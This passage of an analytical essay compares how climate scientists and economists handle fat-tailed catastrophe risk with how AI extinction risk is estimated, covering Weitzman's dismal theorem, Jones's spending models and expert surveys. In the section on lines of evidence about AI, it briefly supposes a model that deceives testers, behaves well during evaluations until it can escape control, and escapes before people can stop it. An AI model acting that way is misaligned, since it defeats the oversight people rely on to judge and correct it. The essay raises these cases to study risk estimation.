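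AR6 reached this range when many of the newest climate models showed more warming than earlier ones, and some had sensitivities above 5°C. Earlier reports had counted models' sensitivities as direct evidence, but AR6 did not, partly because its other lines of evidence already relied on models. Models also share code, so agreement among them is weak confirmation, and developers may retune or discard a version with odd results before anyone else sees it. Models with high sensitivities generally simulated faster warming since the 1970s than was observed, and the few that simulated ancient climates produced results outside the observed ranges.

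The IPCC produced its main temperature projections with simpler models fitted to the assessed ranges. It kept models with high climate sensitivity as physically consistent examples of what the tail might look like. This is a sensible way to treat an extreme case, since people can study its consequences without letting it determine the probability.

### Errors shared by all the lines

AR6 added uncertainty to individual lines of evidence but made no further allowance for unknown unknowns when it combined them. It argued that the lines were unlikely to be "collectively biased" and that the result was not sensitive to any single line. The second argument is weak for the upper tail, because Sherwood and colleagues' upper limit rises from 4.7°C to 6.4°C when evidence from ancient climates is left out. AR6 acknowledged some of this doubt by giving the upper end of its range only medium confidence.

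AR6's close agreement with Sherwood and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because AR6 drew on their assessment, which four of the relevant AR6 chapter's coordinating and lead authors had helped write.

A small chance of a shared error matters much more in the far tail of a distribution than near its middle. Suppose, for illustration, that the main analysis gives a 5% chance of more than 5°C and a 0.1% chance of more than 10°C, but there is a 10% chance that a shared error has made the analysis wrong and the true figures are 20% and 5%. The overall chance of more than 5°C rises from 5% to 6.5%, while the chance of more than 10°C rises about sixfold, to 0.6%. Leaving out an allowance for shared errors is therefore defensible for a range that ends at 5°C, but much harder to defend for an estimate of extreme catastrophe.

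Critics have since attacked the range from both sides. In 2025 a US Energy Department report objected to Sherwood and colleagues' "subjective Bayesian priors" and outdated inputs, according to the blog post *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025). The complaint about priors is not very persuasive. An "objective" prior follows a mathematical rule, but somebody still has to choose the rule. The main alternative prior Sherwood and colleagues tried made high sensitivities more probable.

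Newer data have raised the opposite concern, that the tail is too thin. The Earth is absorbing more energy than it emits, and *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth* (Douville, 2026) notes that this imbalance has more than doubled in recent decades, much faster than models simulate or than was expected in AR6. A team at ETH Zurich compared models with recent observations and found that the models that matched best project more warming than the consensus. Gergana Gyuleva, who led the study, expects warming to be "25% higher" for a given emissions path, according to IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Researchers do not yet know why the imbalance has grown so fast. Cleaner air or natural variation could explain some of the growth, so it does not yet prove that climate sensitivity is high.

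Even a moderate revision would matter for the tail. Gyuleva's figure is for future warming along an emissions path, but if every value in AR6's distribution for climate sensitivity were also 25% too low, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C would be about 17% instead of 5%, because 17% is the chance AR6 now implies for more than 4°C. Sensitivity is only one source of the tail. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, adds the possibility that land and oceans will absorb less carbon as the world warms.

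### Lines of evidence about AI

AI has at least three candidates for separate lines of evidence. Incident records resemble the historical temperature record. Evaluations of what a model can do and how it behaves resemble studies of feedback processes. The third candidate is theory, such as the argument that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off. Theory plays the role that physics plays in climate science, but it has been tested far less.

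These lines of evidence are much less independent than the climate ones. Theory influences which behaviours evaluators look for and which events people record as warning signs. Language models also learn from text that includes stories and theories about dangerous AI, so a model that deceives its testers may partly be reproducing that text. AI companies produce much of the evidence and can choose what to publish, which is a stronger version of the problem that arises when climate modellers discard odd results.

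Extrapolation would cause the most serious error shared by incident records and evaluations. Both concern existing systems, while most accounts of extinction involve more capable ones. If a future model could recognise tests and behave well until it had a chance to escape control, its evaluations and incident record would both be reassuring, and both would be misleading for the same reason.

Treating such lines of evidence as independent can greatly change an estimate. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, and incidents, evaluations and theory each favour it by three to one. The probability rises to 75% if the three are independent, but only to 25% if they all repeat one underlying argument. Wrongly assuming independence can also produce false comfort. Three lines that each count against catastrophe by three to one would reduce the 10% to 0.4% if they were independent,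 but only to about 4% if they repeated one argument.

Climate researchers also have an equation that converts measurements of feedbacks into degrees of warming. The closest equivalent for AI would describe how AI systems speed up AI research. If each advance led to a further fraction f of an advance, total progress would be 1/(1 − f) times the initial advance, and when f is close to 1, small errors in it would again produce large errors in the result. But nobody has established that f stays constant as systems improve. Even a perfect forecast of progress would not give the probability that people lose control of AI or die.

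The past is also less helpful for estimating AI risk than for estimating climate risk. Ice ages and ancient warm periods show how the climate responded to conditions far outside modern experience, but we have no record of an earlier civilisation that built machines more capable than itself. Older AI models provide a short history, but none was capable enough to show whether such machines would cause a catastrophe.

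Finally, climate researchers measure and try to predict the same quantity, temperature, so 1.5°C of warming is part of the way to 5°C. Benchmark scores and incident counts have no such relation to extinction, so a score can double without the danger doubling.

People estimating AI risk can still use the methods that made the climate work convincing. They can show how their estimate changes when each line of evidence is removed in turn, name the errors that would affect several lines at once, and state what would have to be true for the risk to be very high or very low. They can also use today's models to predict how the next generation will behave in specified tests, then report how accurate those predictions were. Turning the evidence into a probability would still require a large contribution from expert judgement.

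## Working out what a fat tail does to expected loss

Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 million, for example, is an expected loss of $10,000. Economists compare expected losses with the cost of preventing them. This works well when the tail is thin, because leaving out the most extreme outcomes hardly changes the average. With a fat tail, the average can depend mostly on those extreme outcomes, which estimators know least about.

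### How a cap can decide the answer

Suppose losses start at 1, in whatever unit, and the chance of a loss greater than x is x^(−a). Suppose no loss can exceed a cap c, such as the value of everything people own. The expected loss is then 1 + (c^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), or 1 + ln c if a is exactly 1.

| Exponent a | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
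| 1 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |

With an exponent of 2, the expected loss is about 2 whatever the cap, but with an exponent of 0.5, every hundredfold increase in the cap raises the expected loss about tenfold. In the second case, two analysts could agree on the probability of every loss up to 100 and still disagree a hundredfold about the expected loss if one caps losses at 100 and the other at a million.

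### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate economics is in a similar position. His "dismal theorem" derives a fat tail from limited knowledge alone, so it does not depend on the feedbacks that give climate sensitivity its long tail. The argument has five steps.

1. Let consumption today be 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. Weitzman works with its logarithm, y = ln C, and in effect writes y = μ + sz. Here μ is a known average, z is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, and s is a scale parameter that multiplies the shock, loosely as climate sensitivity multiplies the effect of emissions. Nobody knows s.
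2. People learn about s from n past observations, using Bayes' rule. Their prior probability for each value of s is proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values improbable but never rules them out.
3. To predict y, they average over every value of s that is still possible. If the shocks are normal, each value of s gives a thin-tailed bell curve, but the average mixes narrow curves with wide ones. The result, called the posterior-predictive distribution, is a Student t distribution. Far from the centre its density falls like |y|^(−(n+k)), which is a power law.
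4. People have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that they are equally reluctant to gamble a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), where η measures their risk aversion. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η, so halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
5. The theorem asks how much people today would give up for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. Apart from a discount factor, the answer is the average of C^(−η), or e^(−ηy). As y falls, this value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of y, so the average is infinite.

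Suppose n + k is 10. Moving from y = −10 to y = −20 divides the density by about 1,000, but with η at 2 it multiplies the value of an extra unit by 485 million. More data only moves the problem to more extreme values of y. If n + k is 100, the same move divides the density by about 10^30, which more than offsets the rise in value. But between y = −100 and y = −200, the density again falls by a factor of about 10^30, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of almost 10^87.

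The infinity comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. At y = −10, consumption is 22,000 times lower than today, so someone who now lives on $20,000 a year would have about 90 cents a year. Everyone would have starved long before consumption fell that far.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman therefore added a floor, D, below which people die, and derived it from the value of a statistical life. That value is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

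Let λ be this value as a multiple of annual consumption. With η at 2, the floor is D = 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman took 100 as a rough value of λ for one human life, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. He thought λ would be much higher for civilisation, or for all life on Earth. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

With a floor, the answer is finite. The formal theorem is that, for any fixed amount of evidence, the answer grows without limit as λ does. Conversely, for any fixed λ, enough evidence brings the answer to its true value. The practical question is whether the evidence is strong enough for the chosen λ, and nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation. In one of Weitzman's examples, λ is 1,000 and people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Repeating his calculation with λ at 100 gives 33%.

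Weitzman also needed to show that the real climate tail might be fat enough to matter. From 22 studies cited in AR4, he took a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C. He then allowed for carbon that warming might release from permafrost and other natural stores. After rounding, this gave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman called these figures "unbelievably crude", and they now look much too high. AR6 implies a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C. The same allowance for released carbon raises that 5°C to about 7°C, compared with Weitzman's unrounded 11.5°C.

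In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010), the economist who pioneered models of the costs and benefits of climate policy, had already objected that averaging the 22 studies' extreme values ignores what they jointly imply. If studies rely on partly independent data, combining them should shorten the tail. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the studies were competing models rather than repeated measurements, and that he would still find the tail disturbing if its probability were 2% instead of 5%. Nordhaus was right about the method. When Sherwood and colleagues later combined separate lines of evidence, the tail got shorter.

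Weitzman took the theorem as a reason for more caution about emissions, but wrote that it does not show how much more. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change, and he left open how to compare climate change with other catastrophes. In his reply to Nordhaus, he added that the most extreme outcomes would probably never happen and that his argument did not require radical change almost immediately.

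### Whether real losses have such a tail

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought the theorem needed very special assumptions. He illustrated this with planners who must decide how close to an earthquake fault people may build. They start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then consider the worst in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance eventually levels off, rare earthquakes matter but the planners still get an answer. If it keeps growing, as in the dismal theorem, no best policy exists.

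A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss of welfare infinite. Weitzman assumed a power law for the logarithm of consumption, a much stronger assumption than a power law for consumption itself. If instead the chance of consumption falling below a fraction x of its normal level is proportional to x^k, the expected loss is infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1.

Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for all falls of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculated that with k at 3, the theorem would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than people normally show. These estimates are useful evidence about ordinary disasters but much weaker evidence about a global one, because a country whose economy collapses can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.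 The lower estimate for the worst falls also suggests that the tail gets fatter further out, although it is based on few cases.

He also tried to cap climate sensitivity itself, at around 12°C, using an ice-core record of temperature and carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated such a cap in his 2009 article. Even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, so the loss of welfare could still have a fat tail.

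### Whether extreme poverty is infinitely bad

The other special assumption is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gave the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function, which has no floor, implies that they should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10 billion or far lower. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same type of function in all his models. If it fails for catastrophes, Nordhaus's recommendation of gradual emissions cuts also depends on an unreliable assumption. That is a fair reply to Nordhaus, but it does not show that the function is suitable for catastrophes.

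Robert Pindyck, another economist, put a limit on how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reports that under some limits a fat-tailed risk can be preferable to a thin-tailed one. For example, at 700 parts per million, Weitzman's thin-tailed curve gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming, which is higher than the chance his fat-tailed curve gives. If 5°C were enough to ruin civilisation and further warming couldn't make things worse, the thin-tailed curve would describe the more dangerous world. A 29% chance of ruin would plainly justify strong action, so the case for it need not depend on a fat tail.

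Millner defended the theorem against several objections before concluding that the utility function was the real problem. One group of critics had noted that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not make it right to save everything. If people can set aside a guaranteed amount for the future, consumption cannot fall below that amount, and the best amount to save is finite. Nordhaus similarly objected that the theorem leaves out policy. Millner answered that no climate policy guarantees future consumption, since even strict emissions cuts leave some chance of disaster.

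He then put policy into the calculation. Suppose the probability density for warming of T degrees falls like T^(−g), and that consumption at high temperatures is proportional to T^(−γ). Spending on emissions cuts can raise g and so make the tail thinner. The expected loss is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

If g is 2, as in Roe and Baker's formula for climate sensitivity, and γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's model, the expected loss is infinite when risk aversion is 1.5 or more. Under a steeper damage function from Weitzman, with γ at about 6.7, risk aversion of 1.15 is enough. The theorem therefore needs less unusual assumptions than Nordhaus suggested. However, the calculation still relies on temperatures at which, as Millner remarks of such models, the economy would keep functioning even though blood would boil.

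Millner proposes a utility function under which extreme poverty is terrible but not infinitely bad. A parameter controls how terrible it is. In his example, the value of a future unit of consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as the parameter rises from 0.001 to 1, and hardly changes above 1. This function removes the infinity and, for higher values of the parameter, most of the sensitivity, but somebody still has to justify the choice. Society's loss may also be unlimited even when every individual's utility is limited, because Millner shows that a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can make the total infinite.

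He also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's proof that, if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable outcomes cannot reverse a clear preference between two policies. This is a good reason to ignore one-in-a-trillion scenarios in most decisions, but it doesn't justify ignoring a 1% risk, because how improbable an outcome must be depends on the bounds and on how close the decision is.

Millner's last objection is that the theorem assumes a constant population living on almost nothing, when in reality most of those people would die. A measure of welfare therefore needs a rule for changes in population. He favours subtracting a fixed threshold from each living person's utility and adding up the results. An empty world then scores zero, which is far, but not infinitely, worse than a flourishing world. This describes a catastrophe that kills everyone much better than consumption falling towards zero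 does.

### Learning in time to change course

Nordhaus and other critics also argued that people will learn how sensitive the climate is and can cut emissions faster if it proves highly sensitive. Weitzman replied that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for this to be safe. In a 2011 article, he gave the example of a concentration that peaks at 800 parts per million. Even if all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years.

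A simple model in Millner's paper supports both sides. Very high warming takes the longest to develop, which leaves more time to act but also makes a very sensitive climate hard to recognise. In that model, if a climate with a sensitivity of 3°C had warmed by 1.9°C a century after carbon dioxide doubled, one with a sensitivity of 6°C would have warmed by 2.4°C, and one with a sensitivity of 12°C by only 2.7°C. Weitzman accepted that learning could in principle settle the debate, but said in 2009 that no cost-benefit analysis had formally modelled learning.

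AI differs from climate in both respects. A company can stop training a model within a day, so AI has no equivalent of carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for centuries. But if a system escaped human control, people might not learn how dangerous it was until they could no longer stop it.

### Weitzman's more moderate version

In 2011 Weitzman called the infinity "a side show" that had distracted people from the main problem, the answer's strong dependence on assumptions about the tail. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) called the theorem, taken literally, "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. He presented it instead as a "cautionary tale" and said that its relevance to policy was an empirical question.

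His new model had only two futures, a normal one and a catastrophic one with probability p. Cutting emissions raises consumption by the same small percentage in both. If normal consumption is 1 and η is 2, the value of a small cut is proportional to (1 − p) + p/C, where C is now consumption in the catastrophe. With p at 1%, a catastrophe that destroys 90% of consumption raises the value of the cut by 9%. One that destroys 99% doubles it, and one that destroys 99.9% makes it 11 times as high. Severity therefore matters a lot even in this finite model. But the last figure should not be taken too seriously, because it assumes that a small percentage improvement is still worth having when almost everything is gone.

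Simon Dietz tested the idea in a full climate-economics model, with losses capped at 99% of consumption. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) reports his results for emissions that stabilise at 550 parts per million. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $378 with a very low discount rate (how much less future welfare counts each year) and $224 with a higher rate and greater risk aversion. The US government's estimate from the same model was about $43, but it used higher discount rates and differed in other ways. The fat tail probably explains a good part of the gap, but discounting still matters a lot, contrary to Weitzman's early suggestion that it might be secondary.

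### Extinction has a probability and a value

Because human extinction is a single event, its expected loss is its probability p times the loss V, and this product is finite unless V is infinite. Uncertainty about p cannot bring in ever larger losses the way uncertainty about the scale does in the dismal theorem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat even a small p(doom) as overwhelming.

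Most of the difficulty is in choosing V. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Multiplying that by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion, so a 1% chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $800 trillion, or about seven years of the world's economic output. This figure is rough, since people in poorer countries can't pay nearly as much to reduce their risks. Frank also asks whether the value of a civilisation is merely the sum of the lives in it. Counting 10 trillion future people at the same value would make the expected loss 1,250 times higher.

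The value given to extinction therefore matters as much as its probability. An infinite value would make the probability irrelevant, because a 10% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would both have an infinite expected loss. The loss could again have a fat tail if V itself were uncertain and open-ended, for example because nobody could put a limit on how many people might otherwise live. Anyone who uses that argument should state the view it relies on about the value of the future separately from the probability of extinction.

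### Jones's finite calculations

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out what a finite value of life implies for AI. According to DT Next, he first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19.

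The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If a programme removed only a fifth of it, the same reasoning would justify spending about 1% of GDP a year. Using his full model, which accounts for how effective spending is, Jones finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if one places no value on future generations.

*preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter by Klement, lists some of the model's results. If the assumed extinction risk is halved, spending is still 8.3% of GDP a year. It is 5.9% if spending removes 20% of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value future generations. These amounts are far larger than what anyone spends on AI safety, but they are finite, and readers can see which assumptions produce them. The least certain assumption is how much risk the money would remove, since nobody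 has shown how much a given amount of safety spending reduces the chance of extinction.

In an earlier model by Jones, AI is a source of both growth and danger. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that summarises and extends that model, describes the decision as how much existential risk to tolerate for unusually fast growth.

How much risk is worth taking depends on risk aversion. Suppose AI would either kill everyone, with probability p, or permanently raise consumption from 1 to 10. Let death have a utility of 0, and suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. With η at 1, utility is 6 + ln C, and the gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 8.3 is more than 6, so the maximum acceptable risk is 28%. With η at 2, utility is 7 − 1/C, and the maximum is 13%. Even unlimited consumption would then not justify a risk of more than one in seven, because utility can never exceed 7. A limit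 on utility therefore keeps implausibly large benefits from dominating the decision, much as Millner's limit does for implausibly large losses.

The post adds the possibility of growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If consumption would double anyway, the limits in the example fall to 19% and 6%. They would fall further if people could get the same benefits later and more safely, or if they also cared about future generations. The calculation also assumes that everyone shares the gains, but the people who decide to take the risk might benefit far more than the people exposed to it.

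### The insurance argument

Weitzman thought of emissions cuts as insurance against catastrophe. In his reply to Nordhaus, he imagines a homeowner with two equally credible advisers. One says full fire insurance is unnecessary, and the other says it is essential. Tossing a coin would be foolish, because wrongly going without insurance costs far more than wrongly buying it.

This argument works for AI without a fat tail. Suppose a government finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the probability of extinction at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. The government's estimate should be the average, about 5%, nearly all of which comes from the more worried expert. Its doubt about that expert halves the estimate but does not make it negligible.

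The comparison with insurance is weaker in other ways. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Insurance also pays the owner after a fire, and nobody can collect after extinction. Spending on AI safety is therefore more like buying a sprinkler system that nobody has tested in a real fire. It may still be worthwhile, depending on how much it reduces the risk.

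### Rival catastrophes

Nordhaus objected that there are so many conceivable catastrophes that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman replied that he could think of only half a dozen or so serious rivals to climate change, including "runaway computer systems", and that each deserved its own rough estimate. He was more worried about climate change, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. Nordhaus also mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to tails.

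Nordhaus's objection is decisive against treating the loss from extinction as infinite. If every extinction scenario has an infinite expected loss, one with almost no evidence behind it justifies as much public spending as a serious threat. With a finite value, we can rank the scenarios. If we value the loss at $80 quadrillion, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction is worth $80 million, and removing a 1% risk is worth ten million times as much.

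People can still exaggerate the probability when the loss is finite. Each percentage point adds $800 trillion to the expected loss in this calculation, so even a poorly supported 1% would outweigh almost any government budget. A government needs to ask what evidence supports the 1%, and whether the same standard of evidence would give similar figures for many other threats.

Placing a very large value on future generations causes a related problem. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley note that one prominent argument from the interests of future people implies that we should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, so the argument is unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters. Jones's results suggest the same.

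### When the remedy is dangerous too

Preventing one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Weitzman wanted more research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, but warned that this could have nasty unintended consequences. He also noted that carbon dioxide buried underground might escape, and that the tail risks of such remedies need to be weighed against those of climate change. The dismal theorem is no help in this comparison, because if both acting and not acting have an infinite expected loss, it gives no reason to prefer either.

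We can compare catastrophic risks by assigning each a finite loss. Suppose an international ban on advanced AI would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%, but would add a 1% chance of a war over enforcement that kills a tenth of humanity. Counting deaths alone, the ban is clearly worthwhile, because it removes 2 percentage points of extinction risk and adds the equivalent of 0.1 points. If enforcing the ban also created a 3% chance of a permanent world dictatorship, someone who considered that as bad as extinction should oppose the ban.

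The same test applies to a company that builds powerful AI because it expects less careful rivals to build it otherwise. Suppose its system has a 4% chance of causing extinction, and the rivals' system would have a 10% chance. The company's plan reduces the risk from 10% to 4% if it stops the rivals. If the rivals go ahead anyway and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 13.6%. The plan therefore lowers the overall risk only if the company has more than about a 38% chance of stopping them. A company that cites the 10% to justify its work should also publish its estimate of that chance.

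## Asking experts when models give no answer

Ice-sheet models have long been poor at representing the processes that could make ice collapse quickly, and no model turns evidence about AI into a probability of extinction. Researchers in this position can ask specialists for probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining their judgements. It differs from an opinion poll mainly in that researchers put more effort into defining the quantities to be estimated and checking the experts.

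### How an elicitation works

The organisers first choose experts, preferably by a criterion that ignores their opinions, such as publications on the subject. They define each quantity precisely enough that a later measurement could settle it. The experts then practise giving ranges and learn about common errors, above all overconfidence, which makes ranges too narrow. They discuss the evidence but usually answer in private, so that a senior colleague doesn't sway the rest. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a median, a 5th percentile (a value with a 5% chance of being too high) and a 95th percentile.

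The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a widely used way of weighting experts' answers, in which each expert also answers test questions whose answers the organisers know. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, match this pattern no better than the expert being scored. A perfect match scores 1. An expert with four true values below the 5th percentile, four above the 95th and six in each middle interval scores 0.006.

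Cooke multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise experts could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert with a very low calibration score usually gets no weight. The final distribution is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

### Ice sheets and tipping points

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They asked 22 specialists how much snowfall, melting and ice flow into the sea would change in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The specialists also judged whether extreme losses in different places tend to occur together, and accounting for these judgments raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

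With 2°C of warming, the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise by 2100 had a median of 26 cm and a 95th percentile of 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. The 95th percentile for total sea level rise with 5°C, which includes glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, was 238 cm.

AR5's highest figure for 2100, 98 cm, was the top of a "likely" range, and AR5 left up to a third of the probability outside that range. The matching figure from the experts is their 83rd percentile, 174 cm, which is about 1.8 times as high. Comparing 98 cm with the experts' upper tail, which is more than twice as high, exaggerates the difference.

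AR6 kept these judgements out of its main projection, which gave a "likely" range of 63–101 cm under very high emissions. It used them, along with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in a separate projection that it labelled low confidence. On that basis, it warned that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out. A port authority with very little tolerance for flooding can use the second projection without anyone mistaking it for the first.

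In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists how likely a major change was in each of five systems: the AMOC, the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. The scientists could answer with an interval, so someone who knew little could give a wide one, such as 5% to 60%. The team used these intervals to derive cautious lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. The bounds were 16% for warming of 2–4°C above the level in 2000 and 56% for greater warming.

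The climate models in AR4 showed the AMOC weakening this century, but none showed it collapsing. The IPCC did not adopt the experts' probabilities as a headline finding, and in AR5 it called a collapse this century "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. That judgement covers only an AMOC collapse, while the experts' 56% is the probability of at least one of five events, so the two are consistent. Quoting the 56% as the chance of an AMOC collapse would badly exaggerate the risk.

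### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey figure for AI comes from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. The median answer was a 5% probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

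This survey lacked the training, test questions and discussion of a full elicitation, but AI Impacts included a good experiment on wording. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for both the version about AI advances in general and the version limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should have had a lower answer than the general one. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

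Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every task by 2047, but they put the same chance on automating every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so most of this 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Critics have focused on who answered the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions because many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Only 15% of those invited responded. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts results suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey.

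AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of this well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI did not produce the result. An informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered near zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the respondents' 45th percentile, which was also 5%. It is still uncertain whether the other non-respondents did resemble the respondents.

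Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what AI researchers believed, and publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't give a researcher a track record in forecasting disasters.

### Specialists and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people spent months writing forecasts, sharing their reasons and revising. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians.

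| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so they paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the specialists, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for specialists overall, though that top fifth was only five people. The method may reward knowing one's colleagues more than knowing the future. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together for years. The organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much, according to the Forecasting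 Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Both groups later proved too slow about AI progress, and the superforecasters more so. They had given 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The specialists had given 8.6%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* gives the average probability assigned to AI advances that did occur as 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for specialists. (A score based only on advances that occurred cannot penalise people who expect too much.)

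Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and again found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

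Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this explains only part of their disagreement with the specialists about the risk of extinction. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. Assuming this timing therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

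The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out what the rest of the disagreement was about. In 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. The institute reported that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

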